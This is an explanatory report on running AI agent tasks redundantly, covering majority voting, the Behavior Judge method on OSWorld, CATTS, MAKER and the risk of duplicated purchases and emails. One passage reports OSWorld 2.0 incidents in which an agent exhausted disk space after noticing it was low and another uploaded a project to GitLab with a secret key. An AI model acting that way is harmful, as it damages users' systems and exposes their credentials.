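# Redundant execution of AI agent tasks that have real-world side effects

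## Why repeating a task helps a computation and multiplies a purchase

Redundant execution is the practice of running the same task several times and choosing or combining the results. Engineers use it when a single computer or program is not reliable enough, and it is attractive for AI agents because their results vary a good deal between runs. An AI agent is a program in which a language model works through a task by choosing an action, carrying it out and reading the result before choosing the next. *Revisable by Design* (Zhai, Li and Wang, 2026) reserves the word "agent" for systems whose plans have observable side effects, such as writing a file or sending a message, which excludes chatbots that only answer questions.

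Agents act through tool calls. The model writes a structured request, and the software around it passes the request to a search engine, a database, a mail server or a shop and returns the reply. Agents already publish posts, charge cards, send email and trigger software deployments this way, as Li writes in *Where Does Exactly-Once Live?* (2026).

Many of these agents belong to outside companies. The delegator, the person or program that hands over the task, cannot see how a vendor's agent works and receives only the result and whatever account of the work the vendor chooses to give. A delegator who doubts one vendor's agent cannot audit the model, but can give the same task to two more vendors and compare what they return. Each run of the task, whether by the same agent or a different one, is called a replica.

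### Voting on a computation

*Scaling Agents for Computer Use* (Gonzalez-Pumariega, Tu and colleagues, 2026) describes agents that often succeed at a long task on one attempt and fail badly on the next. If the task is to produce an answer, the simplest remedy is a majority vote, which keeps the answer that most replicas gave. The mathematical case for voting goes back to Condorcet's jury theorem of 1785. If each voter is right more than half the time and the voters err independently, the chance that the majority is right approaches certainty as the number of voters grows.

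Software engineers took up the idea under the name N-version programming. Several teams write a program from the same specification without talking to each other, all the versions run on every input, and the system uses the majority output. In 1986 Knight and Leveson tested the assumption that the versions fail independently, with 27 programmers at two universities, and found that the versions failed on the same inputs more often than that assumption implies.

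In *N-Version Programming with Coding Agents*, Ron, Baudry and Monperrus (2026) repeated that experiment with coding agents from several vendors in place of the students. Of 69 attempts, 48 produced a program that passed the entry test, and the researchers ran those 48 on a million random inputs. Two or more programs failed together on 429 inputs, compared with about 115 expected if they failed independently. Many had made the same geometric mistake, computing the circle through three points instead of the smallest circle that contains them. Voting still reduced the average number of failures, from 387 for a single program to 131 for a majority vote among three. Much of the gain came from outvoting one bad program, whose 10,469 failures were more than half of the total. The median number of failures was zero with or without a vote.

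Models make correlated errors even when they come from different vendors. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) compared 71 models on multiple-choice questions. When two models were both wrong, they gave the same wrong answer about 60 percent of the time, compared with one third by chance. More accurate models shared more of their errors, even across companies. According to *Model Capability Dominates* (2026), a study of competition mathematics, N attempts whose errors have an average correlation of ρ are equivalent to N / (1 + (N − 1)ρ) independent attempts. At ρ = 0.3, eight attempts are equivalent to about 2.6 independent ones.

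A vote can even give a worse result than a single model. In *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026), a majority vote among 15 models scored 0.843, while the best single model scored 0.905. A delegator would have done better to ask that model alone, but delegators seldom know beforehand which model is best. Panels of models for fact checking and code review are spreading nonetheless, according to *State-dependent error correlations shape voting thresholds in committees of AI agents* (2026). Part of their appeal must be that surplus answers are easy to discard. An answer that loses the vote is only text, and the delegator can delete it without leaving any side effects.

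### Five kinds of action

A side effect is a change that a run makes outside itself, and deleting the losing answer does not undo it. If the task includes sending an email, three replicas will have sent three emails before the delegator can compare their results. Running the replicas on separate computers does not prevent this, because they may still reach shared state, which is anything that several replicas can change. Gonzalez-Pumariega and colleagues name email, cloud storage and shopping carts as places where runs in separate virtual machines can interfere with one another.

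How much a repeat matters depends on the action. The table sorts actions into five kinds, with examples from buying a laptop for an office.

| Kind of action | Example | After three replicas have each done it |
|---|---|---|
| Read-only | Look up a price | Nothing has changed |
| Idempotent | Set the delivery address to a given street and number | One address, the same as after one replica |
| Reversible | Create a file of notes in a shared folder | Three files; someone can delete two |
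| Offset only by compensation | Order a laptop that the shop takes back for a fee | Three orders; cancelling two costs two fees |
| Irreversible | Email the finance department about the purchase | Three emails in the department's inbox |

A read-only action fetches information and should change nothing. Web developers call such requests safe, and *Safe*, an entry in MDN's web development reference, gives an ordinary page request as an example.

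An idempotent action may change something, but doing it twice has the same effect as doing it once. MDN gives the example of deletion. The first request removes the item and the second gets a reply that nothing is there, but the server ends up in the same state either way. By contrast, every request to add an item to a cart adds another. (Some services make even that kind of request safe to repeat if it carries a label called an idempotency key.) The guarantee covers repeats of the same request, and agents from three vendors may well send different ones. If they spell the delivery address three ways, the account keeps whichever version arrived last. Zhai and colleagues instead use "idempotent" for actions that change nothing at all, which this report calls read-only.

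*Can You Undo It?* (Waghmare and Sufi, 2026) classifies agents' tools by whether their actions are reversible, meaning that they have an exact undo. An action is reversible only if someone recorded the earlier state in full, the party whose authority the agent acts under can restore that state without anyone else's help, and no outsider has seen the changed state or acted on it. Even then, an undo can do damage. In one of the paper's tests, an agent edited a file, a second writer changed a different paragraph, and restoring the saved copy erased the second writer's work in all four test files. When several replicas write to one file, undoing one replica's edit can erase another's work in the same way.

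Other actions can't be undone exactly, but a further action, called a compensation, can offset them. Zhai and colleagues give the example of cancelling a booked ticket for a fee. *Atomix* (2026), which describes software that manages agents' tool calls, puts refundable purchases in a similar class, "reversible-with-cost". The offset is never quite complete. Li counts a double charge as a duplicate even if the agent later refunds it, reasoning that the customer's card was still charged twice.

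Irreversible actions have no adequate compensation; the standard example is a settled bank transfer. Papers disagree about email. Zhai and colleagues treat a sent email as something a correction can offset, but Li and *Atomix* class it as irreversible. Waghmare and Sufi put every intended delivery of content to outsiders in their most severe class, even when the sender can delete the stored message. The stricter view fits duplicates better, because explaining that the second email was a mistake requires sending a third.

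The kinds of effect overlap, because whether repeating an action adds to its effect is separate from whether the effect can be undone. Deleting the only copy of a file is both idempotent and irreversible. Three replicas do no more damage than one, and none of them can restore the file. A delegator considering redundancy should first ask whether repeating the task would add to its effect.

Reads can also have side effects. A server may log every request, as MDN points out, so three replicas may leave three entries. Services limit how many requests a client may make in a given time, so replicas that share an account can use up each other's allowance. Some requests that look like reads also change data. MDN's *Safe (HTTP Methods)* notes that a web server cannot enforce the rule that a page request changes nothing, so the application's programmers have to follow it. Similarly, Waghmare and Sufi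 note that a database query beginning with SELECT may call a function that alters data. A booking site may hold a seat while it quotes a fare, so three agents comparing prices can make three seats unavailable until the holds expire. *Agent Reliability Profiles in Financial Services* (2026), which grades the actions of agents in finance, lists placing a hold as a transaction and rates it only partly reversible.

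### Three agents and one laptop

Take three vendor agents, each of which succeeds at a task with probability 0.9, and suppose that they fail independently. The task is a computation, say adding up a year's invoices, and the delegator goes by majority vote. The vote is right whenever at least two agents are right:

- all three are right with probability 0.9³ = 0.729;
- exactly two are right with probability 3 × 0.9² × 0.1 = 0.243;
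- so at least two are right with probability 0.972.

Redundancy has cut the failure rate from 10 percent to 2.8 percent.

Now the delegator tells the same three agents to buy one laptop, and no agent knows about the others. Success now means that an agent places the order, and failure means that it doesn't. The probabilities are the same as before.

| Agents that succeed | Probability | Vote on the computation | Laptops bought |
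|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.001 | Fails | None |
| 1 | 0.027 | Fails | One, as intended |
| 2 | 0.243 | Succeeds | One too many |
| 3 | 0.729 | Succeeds | Two too many |

The expected number of laptops is 3 × 0.9 = 2.7. When two or more agents do their job, the vote succeeds, but the purchase also happens more than once. The probability of buying exactly one laptop, as the delegator wants, is 0.027, compared with 0.9 for a single agent. A vote on the agents' reports would not reveal the problem, because in the most likely case all three agents correctly report that the order went through.

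More reliable agents make duplicate purchases more likely. If each of three agents succeeds with probability p, the chance of two or more purchases is 3p² − 2p³, which rises towards 1 as p does. At p = 0.99, the vote on the computation is right 99.97 percent of the time, but the chance of buying exactly one laptop is 0.03 percent, and the expected number bought is 2.97. The chance of buying exactly one, 3p(1 − p)², peaks at 44 percent when p = 1/3, where each agent fails two times out of three.

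Correlated errors make the vote less reliable. If the agents always fail together, its success rate drops back to 0.9. The correlation doesn't change the expected number of laptops, which stays at 2.7.

Assuming that a failing agent buys nothing makes redundancy look better than it is, because an agent can also fail by ordering the wrong model, which still leaves a charge. The delegator can cancel the surplus orders, but this doesn't help much, since each cancellation is another write that may cost money or fail.

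### The research and the writes

Most tasks mix computation with actions such as purchases. To buy a laptop, an agent reads product pages, compares prices, checks stock and delivery dates, and chooses a model before it places an order and perhaps sends an email. It can repeat the research three times with little downside beyond computing time and the occasional rate limit, but it can't do the same with the order or the email. Zhai and colleagues make the same distinction within the agent's state. What the agent has learned is data, which can always be removed by cutting back its context, but its effects on the world can be undone only as far as the individual actions allow. They argue that once an agent has taken an action that needs compensation, better planning can't avoid the overhead, and that the remedy is to change the tools or postpone the irreversible steps.

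Writes seem to make up the smaller part of an agent's work. Waghmare and Sufi labelled 536 tools that agents can call, 333 of them as having "no effect". The labels are drafts and may understate the tools' effects: when one of the two researchers reviewed 148 of them with AI help, 67 moved to a more severe class. They also replayed 1,209 recorded benchmark runs that involved no attack. A plain read/write rule would have required approval for 1,895 of the 8,761 tool calls, or between one and two calls in a run of about seven. All those runs used a single model, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, on benchmark tasks, so the proportion is a rough guide to other vendors' agents. Still, it suggests that a delegator could repeat most of a typical task and would need to guard only a few steps.

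Those steps are harder to find than to count, but tools can carry labels that help identify them. A blog post from the Model Context Protocol (2026), a standard for connecting agents to tools, describes labels that let a tool's maker state whether the tool only reads, whether its changes are destructive, whether it is safe to call again with the same arguments, and whether it reaches outside systems. A tool without labels is assumed to make destructive changes and to be unsafe to repeat. The labels are only hints, though, and a server can label a tool read-only even if it deletes files. A delegator who hires vendor agents may see neither the labels nor the calls.

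One option is to split the task just before the agent sends anything out, and repeat only the first part. *Agent Reliability Profiles in Financial Services* rates drafts and recommendations as fully reversible and payments as irreversible. It puts handing work to further agents in a separate class, "amplifying", and the laptop calculation shows that the word can apply literally. If three agents each draft an order, the delegator can compare the drafts, and a vote can select the best one. Someone still has to place a single order, with a safeguard to prevent a second.

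Systems that try to combine redundancy with real effects differ mainly in how they keep an effect from being repeated. Some rely on an instruction to the model, others on the software around it, on the delegator, or on a service that rejects repeated requests. The questions to ask about each system are therefore what the replicas repeat, what happens only once, and who or what enforces that limit.

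## Ten attempts on copied machines: Behavior Judge on OSWorld

Behavior Judge is a method for running an agent several times on one task and keeping the best run. Gonzalez-Pumariega and colleagues developed it at Simular, which builds agents that operate computers. Each run carries out the whole task, including the writes, on its own copy of a computer. Edits from the runs that aren't kept do no harm, because the researchers can delete the copies that hold them. The best result came from combining runs by OpenAI and Anthropic models.

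### Desktop tasks in virtual machines

Most of the evidence comes from OSWorld, a set of 369 computer tasks that Xie, Zhang and colleagues published in *OSWorld* (2024). In a typical task, the agent has to hide the spreadsheet rows that contain "N/A" or make the colours of a photo more vivid. The tasks use ordinary programs such as Chrome, LibreOffice and the mail program Thunderbird, and about a quarter of them need more than one program.

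Each attempt runs in a virtual machine, a computer that exists as software on another computer and has its own disk, operating system and screen. The host computer can save a snapshot of the virtual machine's whole state and restore it at any time. A snapshot and a setup script give every attempt at a task the same files and open windows.

The agent receives a screenshot and replies with a short piece of code, such as a click at given screen coordinates, and the host runs that code inside the virtual machine. When the agent stops, a script retrieves the resulting files or settings and checks them against the task. Computer science students who had never used the software completed 72.36 percent of the tasks, while the best model in 2024 completed 12.24 percent.

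### How the judge chooses

Gonzalez-Pumariega and colleagues run several rollouts of their agent, Agent S3, in parallel, each in its own virtual machine and from the same starting state. Agent S3 is a program that lets a language model either click and type or write code that edits files directly. Rollouts by the same model differ because its output is partly random, and the researchers can also use different models for different rollouts.

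A language model then writes a factual narrative of each rollout. For every action, it receives a screenshot from before the action, the action, and a screenshot from three seconds afterwards, and it records what changed. For clicks and drags, the software also marks the pointer's position and enlarges the area around it, because an agent can miss the Save button without noticing, and that one error can make the task fail. The narrative contains these facts and the first and last screenshots, and omits anything irrelevant to the task.

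Another language model acts as the judge. It reads all the narratives side by side, cites the facts that distinguish them and picks one rollout. It can choose a single good rollout over nine bad ones because it doesn't use a majority vote. This suits desktop work, where two correct rollouts may take quite different routes and leave slightly different files.

Most of the benefit comes from comparing rollouts side by side. With the weaker model GPT-5 Mini, a single rollout succeeded on 49.8 percent of tasks. Having a judge score ten rollouts one at a time and keeping the highest-scoring one raised this only to 50.4 percent. When the judge compared ten narratives together, the success rate was 60.2 percent, and when it compared screenshots without narratives, the rate was 56.0 percent.

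### What the extra attempts gained

The table gives success rates on 361 of the OSWorld tasks. The figure for a single rollout by Claude Opus 4.5 comes from the *OSWorld-Verified Leaderboard* (2026), where Yutori, a company that makes web agents, copied the official results. The other figures come from Gonzalez-Pumariega and colleagues.

| Rollouts per task | Chosen rollout succeeds (percent) | At least one rollout succeeds (percent) |
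|---|---|---|
| One by GPT-5 | 62.6 | 62.6 |
| One by Claude Opus 4.5 | 66.0 | 66.0 |
| Four by GPT-5 | 66.5 | 74.7 |
| Four by Claude Opus 4.5 | 69.9 | 74.5 |
| Two each by GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4.5 | 71.6 | 79.1 |
| One each by GPT-5, GPT-5 Mini, Gemini 3 and Claude Opus 4.5 | 68.4 | 80.5 |
| Ten by GPT-5 | 69.9 | not reported |
| Five each by GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4.5 | 72.6 | not reported |

Ten GPT-5 rollouts scored 7.3 percentage points higher than one. The mixed group of ten scored higher still, partly because Opus 4.5 is the stronger model. The mixed group scored 6.6 points higher than a single Opus rollout.

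Mixing vendors seems to have helped a little. With four rollouts per task, the GPT-5 and Opus pair beat Opus alone by 1.7 points, or about six tasks. The researchers picked that pair for the larger run because it had done best on these same tasks, which probably inflates its score. The 72.6 percent result beats the students by less than one task, though the researchers describe it as surpassing human performance.

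Adding another vendor's agent can lower a delegator's final success rate. In the group of four different models, at least one model succeeded on 80.5 percent of the tasks, the highest share of any group, but the rollouts the judge chose succeeded on only 68.4 percent. The judge's choices succeeded more often when all four rollouts came from Opus. A weaker agent sometimes solves a task that the others miss, but it also gives the judge more bad rollouts to choose from.

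The judge's choice mattered on only 159 tasks, those where the ten GPT-5 rollouts included both a success and a failure. It picked a successful rollout on 78.4 percent of them, as scored by OSWorld's scripts. The published success rates imply that a random pick would have succeeded on about 62 percent, and that all ten rollouts failed on roughly 75 of the other tasks, so the judge had no successful rollout to pick there.

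The scripts are imperfect. XLANG Lab, which maintains OSWorld, describes in *Introducing OSWorld-Verified* (2025) scripts that rejected valid solutions, such as a spreadsheet formula that differed from the expected one but did the same job. Gonzalez-Pumariega and colleagues reviewed the 35 choices that the scripts had marked wrong and accepted enough of them to raise the judge's accuracy to 92.8 percent. Because they did not recheck the choices marked correct, the review could only raise the figure.

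Of the 12 choices still counted as errors, eight came from mistakes in the narratives. In one, the model missed a minus sign and reported that an agent had set a photo's vibrancy to 17 when the agent had set it to −17. The other four involved agents that didn't recognise edits made by their own code and redid the work by hand, overwriting those edits. The judge chose these failed rollouts because their narratives were longer than those of rollouts that finished the task in a single code step.

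A delegator should take that bias seriously because a vendor's account of its own work may also be long and convincing. Behavior Judge at least builds its narratives from screenshots and recorded actions. A delegator who supplies the virtual machines could record both without seeing inside the vendor's model.

That extension to vendor agents is an inference, because every model in the experiment ran inside Simular's own Agent S3. *LegacyWorld* (2026), a benchmark for agents that operate older software, comes closer to the arrangement needed. Its models came from four companies, including OpenAI, Google and Anthropic, and ran on virtual machines that the researchers controlled, but again through shared software. If a vendor will only run its agent on its own computers, the delegator may not get the screenshots or the disk.

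### Cost, and OSWorld scores since

A GPT-5 rollout cost $0.72 on average, so ten cost $7.20 per task. Selection cost $0.11 for narratives and $0.03 for judging. Ten rollouts completed about 26 more tasks than one, at a cost of nearly $90 in extra rollouts for each additional task. A single agent did best when the total number of steps was small, because dividing the steps among replicas left each with too few to finish.

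*Agent Alpha* (2026), which proposes a tree search over possible actions, criticizes this cost and the lack of shared information between rollouts. If one replica discovers that a menu doesn't help with the task, the other nine may still waste steps on it. Sharing information would save effort but might also make the replicas' errors more similar.

Single agents have overtaken Behavior Judge's scores. Yutori dates the ten-rollout GPT-5 result to October 4, 2025, and the mixed result to December 11, 2025. By August 7, 2026, the mixed result ranked fifteenth, and none of the fourteen systems above it used multiple rollouts. The leading system had reached 90.2 percent, and Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 had reached 86.0 percent by itself. VLAA-GUI, another of the fourteen, scored 76.3 percent with a single rollout by Claude Opus 4.5, and better software around that model raised the score more than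 the additional rollouts did.

Redundancy has less left to gain on OSWorld than on harder tasks. *OSWorld 2.0* (2026), also from XLANG Lab, contains 108 tasks that take a person a median of about 1.6 hours. Claude Opus 4.8 scored 83.5 percent on the older benchmark but fully completed only 20.6 percent of the new one. Its partial score, which Epoch AI's *OSWorld 2.0* defines as the average fraction of checkpoints satisfied per task, was 54.8 percent. Yutori's *OSWorld 2.0 Leaderboard* (2026) lists higher partial scores for newer models, with Claude Fable 5.1 at 77.9 percent and GPT-6 Astra at 72.6 percent as of September 3. Each Opus 4.8 attempt cost about $72, so ten attempts at one task would cost more than $700.

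### Identical copies and disposable losers

The method requires that all replicas start from the same state and that the researchers can discard the losing ones completely. Virtual machines meet both requirements for anything on the disk. *LegacyWorld*, for example, starts each run from a fixed base image, writes the run's changes to a temporary layer and discards that layer after scoring.

*OSWorld 2.0* describes two incidents that show the limits of deleting a virtual machine to undo an agent's mistakes. In one, an agent noticed that the disk had about 398 MB free, downloaded 372 MB of audio anyway and used up the remaining storage. Deleting the virtual machine undoes that mistake. In the other, an agent uploaded a project to the code-hosting service GitLab along with a secret key that someone had left in one of the files. If a losing replica did this on a public site, deleting its machine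 would leave the key exposed.

Gonzalez-Pumariega and colleagues warn that parallel rollouts on a user's live desktop may interfere with one another. Running each rollout in a separate virtual machine prevents interference on the desktop, but rollouts that share an online account can still interfere with one another there.

Suppose three replicas log in to the same shop account to buy a laptop for the office. The first puts a laptop in the cart. The second finds it there and either concludes that the job is done or adds another. The third empties the cart to start clean, just before the first checks out. Any of them might have succeeded alone. The judge also can't tell from a screenshot of the cart which replica added the laptop. Running the replicas one after another would prevent collisions, but the later ones would still start from whatever the earlier ones left behind.

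The eight tasks missing from the results involve this kind of shared state. They use Google Drive, and Gonzalez-Pumariega and colleagues left them out because their test environment lacked the credentials. Leaving them out is normal practice, and XLANG Lab's *OSWorld* explicitly permits it because the tasks often fail during setup. The omission affects the score by at most about two percentage points. According to OSWorld's *Google Account Guideline*, the maintainers don't offer a shared test account because several people using it at once would disrupt each other's resets and evaluations. They advise testers to register a blank account to keep their own files safe.

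Ten rollouts on one Drive account would run into the same conflict. Ten separate accounts would avoid it, but the chosen rollout's document would then be in an account the user doesn't use. *OSWorld 2.0* copies the services themselves, running its own versions of 31 websites, including email, banking and team chat, each with a controlled starting state. A laboratory can do this because its bank holds no real money. A delegator can't copy the user's actual bank, and a payment made in an imitation bank wouldn't reach its recipient.

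### From the chosen copy to the user's machine

On the benchmark, the work ends once the judge has chosen an attempt, because the scripts score the virtual machine itself. A user would want the result on a real computer. The experiments didn't test transferring it there, but OSWorld's infrastructure suggests three ways to do so.

The user could adopt the snapshot, continuing from the chosen virtual machine's saved state. This keeps every local effect, including edited files, installed programs, changed settings and unsent drafts. It works best if the user's computer is already a virtual machine. The saved state is large, though, and XLANG Lab's machine images take up 25 GB even after compression. Adopting the snapshot also discards anything the user has done on the original machine since it was copied, and keeps any unwanted change the judge missed. The user may have to log in to some accounts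 again, because services such as Google can require new verification when the device or network address changes.

**Copying out the files.** OSWorld already fetches files from the virtual machine to the host for scoring. A delegator could do the same, inspect the finished spreadsheet or photo, and put only that file on the user's computer. This is enough for many office tasks, but it misses settings and installed programs unless someone knows which files store them. If the user has edited the same document in the meantime, someone has to merge the two versions, or one will overwrite the other.

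**Replaying the actions.** Because OSWorld records actions as code, a program could repeat the chosen rollout's clicks and keystrokes on the real machine. In principle this can reproduce any effect, including one on a website, but only by performing the action again. The replay can also go wrong, since a click at fixed coordinates may hit the wrong target if a pop-up appears or the window size differs. XLANG Lab had this kind of problem with a setup script that pressed the down key eight times to reach the ninth line of a document. The script worked only if the document had finished loading and the cursor was on the first line. On live websites, a replay may also meet a redesigned page or a test that blocks bots.

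The judge approved the original rollout, but a replay is a new run and can fail even if the original succeeded. The table compares the routes for several kinds of effect.

| Effect of the chosen rollout | Adopt the snapshot | Copy out the files | Replay the actions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Edited spreadsheet | Carries it | Carries it | Repeats the edit, if the screen matches |
| Changed program setting | Carries it | Only with the right settings file | Repeats the change, if the screen matches |
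| Unsent email draft stored on the disk | Carries it | Only with the mail program's files | Writes the draft again |
| Order placed in a real shop | Carries at most a local record | Carries at most a saved receipt | Places another order |
| Email sent through a real server | Carries at most a local record | Carries at most a saved copy | Sends another email |

A sent email is in the recipient's inbox, outside the copied machine, so restoring a disk or moving a file can't affect it. The user wanted the chosen rollout's email to go out, but the other nine rollouts may have sent one too, and none of the three routes can take those back. At GPT-5's success rate on OSWorld, ten rollouts would send about six correct emails on average, plus any faulty ones.

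If all ten rollouts had used an imitation mail server, a replay could send the real email just once, though the replay could still introduce errors. If the replicas use the user's real mailbox, they have to stop before sending, and the delegator has to let only one agent or program, the executor, send the chosen message.

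## Voting on an action before it is carried out once

With a single executor, each replica proposes a write, such as an order for a particular laptop, instead of performing it. The delegator's software compares the proposals and picks one, and the executor carries it out.

*Agentic Test-Time Scaling for WebAgents* (Lee, Erdogan et al., 2026) studies a version of this design for agents that operate a web browser. At every step, the software collects several candidate actions from a model and performs one of them. The full method, called CATTS (Confidence-Aware Test-Time Scaling), is meant to raise the agent's success rate, but it also limits side effects because the website receives only the action performed.

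### How CATTS chooses the next action

The model receives the code of the current web page, in which each element it can act on has a number, and must reply with one of eight commands. It can click element 15, for example, or type a given text into element 22. At each step, the software does the following:

1. It sends the same page and history to the model N times and collects N candidate actions.
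2. It groups candidates that amount to the same action. Two clicks on the same element match exactly. For typed text, searches and final answers, a further model call judges whether two wordings are equivalent, as "N/A" and "Not found" are.
3. It counts the candidates n(a) in each group and computes the group's vote share, p(a) = n(a)/N.
4. It performs the action with the largest share, unless the vote is too close.

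The researchers tried two measures of how close a vote is. One is entropy, H = −Σ p(a) ln p(a), which is zero when all candidates agree and grows as the votes spread over more actions. The other is the margin, Δ, the largest vote share minus the second largest. When H or 1 − Δ exceeds a set threshold, the software passes the decision to an arbiter.

The arbiter is another call to the same model. Its input is the task, the earlier actions, the current page and one candidate from each group. It outputs only the number of the candidate it selects, so it can't alter the action. The table shows what happens with five candidates and a threshold of 0.5 on 1 − Δ.

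| Votes for each action | Entropy | Margin | What the software does |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 0 | 1.0 | Performs the action |
| 4, 1 | 0.50 | 0.6 | Performs the leading action |
| 3, 2 | 0.67 | 0.2 | Asks the arbiter |
| 3, 1, 1 | 0.95 | 0.4 | Asks the arbiter |
| 2, 2, 1 | 1.05 | 0 | Asks the arbiter |

The procedure limits each step to one action, but it doesn't stop the agent from ordering a laptop at step 12 and again at step 15. The software blocks an agent from repeating actions that have no effect, but this check wouldn't catch a second order, which does have an effect.

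### More votes, and sometimes worse results

Lee and colleagues ran most of their tests with the open model gpt-oss-120b. The WebArena-Lite benchmark has 165 tasks on copies of websites such as a shop and a forum, and a program checks the outcome. The Online-Mind2Web benchmark has 300 longer tasks on 136 real websites, and a language model judges the outcome.

| Candidates per step | How the software chooses | WebArena-Lite (percent) | Online-Mind2Web (percent) |
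|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | No choice | 38.8 | 22.6 |
| 5 | Most votes | 42.4 | 20.2 |
| 10 | Most votes | 43.2 | 17.9 |
| 20 | Most votes | 43.0 | 15.1 |
| 5 | Arbiter at every step | 42.8 | 27.4 |
| 5 | CATTS, using entropy | 45.5 | 32.0 |
| 5 | CATTS, using the margin | 47.9 | 30.0 |

On WebArena-Lite, increasing the number of candidate actions from one to ten raised the success rate by 4.4 percentage points and used almost ten times as much text. Increasing it to twenty doubled the text and did not raise the success rate further. On Online-Mind2Web, each increase in the number of votes lowered the success rate.

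Lee and colleagues think vote splitting is the likely cause of that fall. Suppose six of ten candidates search a shop for the same laptop but word the search in three ways, with two votes each, and the other four click on an advertisement. The advertisement wins by four votes to two, even though most of the candidates favour searching. Votes for typed text can split in this way, unlike votes for clicking a numbered element, and a longer task has more steps at which this might happen.

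The evidence for this explanation is weak. The researchers tested grouping on another set of tasks, GoBrowse, where the success rate without grouping fell from 83.3 percent with one candidate to 80.1 percent with 32. Grouping raised the rate by 1.2 points with 8 candidates and by 0.3 points with 16. The procedure already groups candidates on Online-Mind2Web, so vote splitting can explain the fall there only if the grouping missed many matches. It may well have missed them, because the model is instructed to keep two wordings separate when in doubt.

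Even without vote splitting, voting can do harm by making the model's most common mistake more likely. If a model picks the right button 40 percent of the time and the same wrong button 60 percent of the time, a vote among twenty tries picks the right button less than 20 percent of the time.

An arbiter helps with both problems because it can choose an action with few votes, but it can also overrule a correct majority. In one WebArena-Lite task, the agent had to find meat substitutes in an online grocery. Nine of the ten candidate actions were to scroll down, which was correct, but the arbiter chose to click on "Pantry Staples" and the run failed. Across 495 runs, the success rate was 46.9 percent when the arbiter never overruled a large majority and 35.0 percent when it overruled at least one. Part of that gap may come from harder tasks, which take more steps and so give the arbiter more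 chances to overrule a majority. The gap was still the reason CATTS calls the arbiter only on close votes, and CATTS scored higher on both benchmarks than using an arbiter at every step.

The CATTS scores in the table are slightly inflated because they use the thresholds that worked best on the same tasks. On WebArena-Lite, the average score across all the thresholds tried was 45.6 percent. On Online-Mind2Web, the researchers ran each method only once.

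In repeats of the WebArena-Lite test, CATTS beat a plain vote by 1.8 points with Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite and by 6.1 points with Qwen3.5-122B. All the candidates in each vote came from the same model, so it is unknown whether the gains would carry over to a panel of agents from different vendors.

The procedure would also need the vendors' cooperation. Each agent would have to stop after proposing an action, wait for the result of the vote and continue from a browser that it shares with its competitors. The page elements would have to be numbered the same way for every agent. If a vendor returns only a finished result, a delegator can't hold a vote on every click, but can ask each agent to stop before the write and submit a complete order for comparison.

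### A million moves without a mistake

Voting has worked much better on the Towers of Hanoi, a puzzle in which the player moves a stack of disks from one peg to another, one disk at a time, never putting a larger disk on a smaller one. With 20 disks, the shortest solution takes 2²⁰ − 1 = 1,048,575 moves. Meyerson, Paolo and colleagues (*Solving a Million-Step LLM Task with Zero Errors*, 2025) used voting with the small model GPT-4.1 mini to complete it without a wrong move.

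Their system, MAKER, votes on every move. Each vote is a separate call to the model, which receives a strategy for the puzzle, the current position and the previous move, and returns the next move and the position it leads to. The number of votes isn't fixed. MAKER keeps collecting them until one answer is k votes ahead of every other, and the full run used k = 3. If each vote is right with probability p, the votes are independent and all the wrong votes go to the same alternative, then the right answer wins with probability

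p^k / (p^k + (1 − p)^k).

Suppose the model makes one mistake in a thousand moves. Without voting, it would make about a thousand mistakes over the whole puzzle. With a required lead of two votes, the formula gives a 35 percent chance of a perfect run, and with a lead of three it gives 99.9 percent. These figures assume that the mistakes are independent.

Several features of the puzzle make it easy to vote on. A move is three numbers that identify the disk, the peg it leaves and the peg it goes to. Software can compare two moves exactly, so votes can't split over wording. The strategy in the prompt leaves one correct move in each position, whereas a person buying a laptop may have several good next steps. The position is also fully specified and doesn't change during the vote. Because the puzzle exists only as data, a wrong move does no harm outside it.

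Each vote in MAKER also covers as few decisions as possible. If an agent gets each decision right 90 percent of the time, it gets a sequence of ten entirely right only about 35 percent of the time, and the wrong sequences may all differ. Meyerson and colleagues calculate that the cost of reaching a reliable vote grows exponentially with the number of decisions it covers.

### When the replicas agree on the wrong answer

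More votes don't help when the model is usually wrong about a particular step. *LEAD* (Pushkin and Abbé, 2026) applied MAKER's voting rule to Checkers Jumping, a puzzle in which two rows of pieces swap places along a line. OpenAI's o4-mini solved the puzzle in 76 percent of runs with 11 pieces on each side, but in 16 percent with 12. Most of the moves were easy for the model, but on a few hard ones it was wrong more than half the time and tended to make the same mistake.

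Their remedy is similar to CATTS. When the first votes on a move disagree, the software has the model work out eight moves ahead from both the current position and the previous one, then votes again on the moves in those longer attempts. This raised the success rate with 12 pieces to 56 percent. However, if all the first votes agree on a wrong move, the software accepts it without a further check.

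The study also contains the best argument here for using several vendors. Pushkin and Abbé compared the mistakes of four models and found that each had trouble with largely different moves. Suppose that one model is right 40 percent of the time on some step, two others are right 95 percent of the time, and their errors are independent. A vote with one ballot for each model then picks the right move 94 percent of the time, compared with 35 percent for three ballots from the weak model. Pushkin and Abbé suggest such a mixed group but didn't test one. The multiple-choice results from Kim and colleagues are less encouraging, since models from different companies often gave the same wrong answer.

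Repeating a task improves accuracy only up to a point. In *ArcticSwarm*, Yoon, Liu and colleagues (2026) ran one agent twenty times on each of 830 questions that require searching about 100,000 documents. A single run answered 48.4 percent of the questions correctly on average, and a majority vote among all twenty runs answered 62.5 percent correctly. At least one run found the right answer on 79.0 percent of the questions, but the vote missed some of these because the wrong runs converged on the same answer and outvoted the right ones.

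Letting the agents talk to each other can make this worse. In ArcticSwarm, Yoon and colleagues' system, agents post their findings to a shared board, but some of them can't read it while they search. When the first candidate on the board was wrong, the agents kept it as their final answer in 22.3 percent of runs, compared with 32.2 percent when all of them could read the board throughout. A delegator who wants separate opinions from three vendors should collect all the proposals before showing any agent the others.

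### A trip that nobody proposed

Votes on separate steps can also produce a plan that makes no sense. Suppose a delegator asks three agents how an employee should attend a meeting in another city. Agent A proposes flying out and staying in a hotel, Agent B proposes flying out and returning the same day, and Agent C proposes joining by video from home. The delegator then takes a majority vote on each part of the trip.

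| | Fly out | Return the same day | Book a hotel |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agent A | Yes | No | Yes |
| Agent B | Yes | Yes | No |
| Agent C | No | No | No |
| Majority | Yes | No | No |

The employee flies out, doesn't return that day and has nowhere to sleep. Each of the three plans was reasonable, and every decision passed two to one, but no agent proposed this trip. Voting theorists call this the paradox of multiple elections. It can happen without any agent making a mistake, so better agents wouldn't prevent it.

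A vote on whole plans avoids the problem, because the winner is always a plan that some agent proposed. Here each plan gets one vote, so the delegator needs a way to break the tie. The agents could rank all three plans, or a person could choose, and either way the employee gets a workable trip or stays at home.

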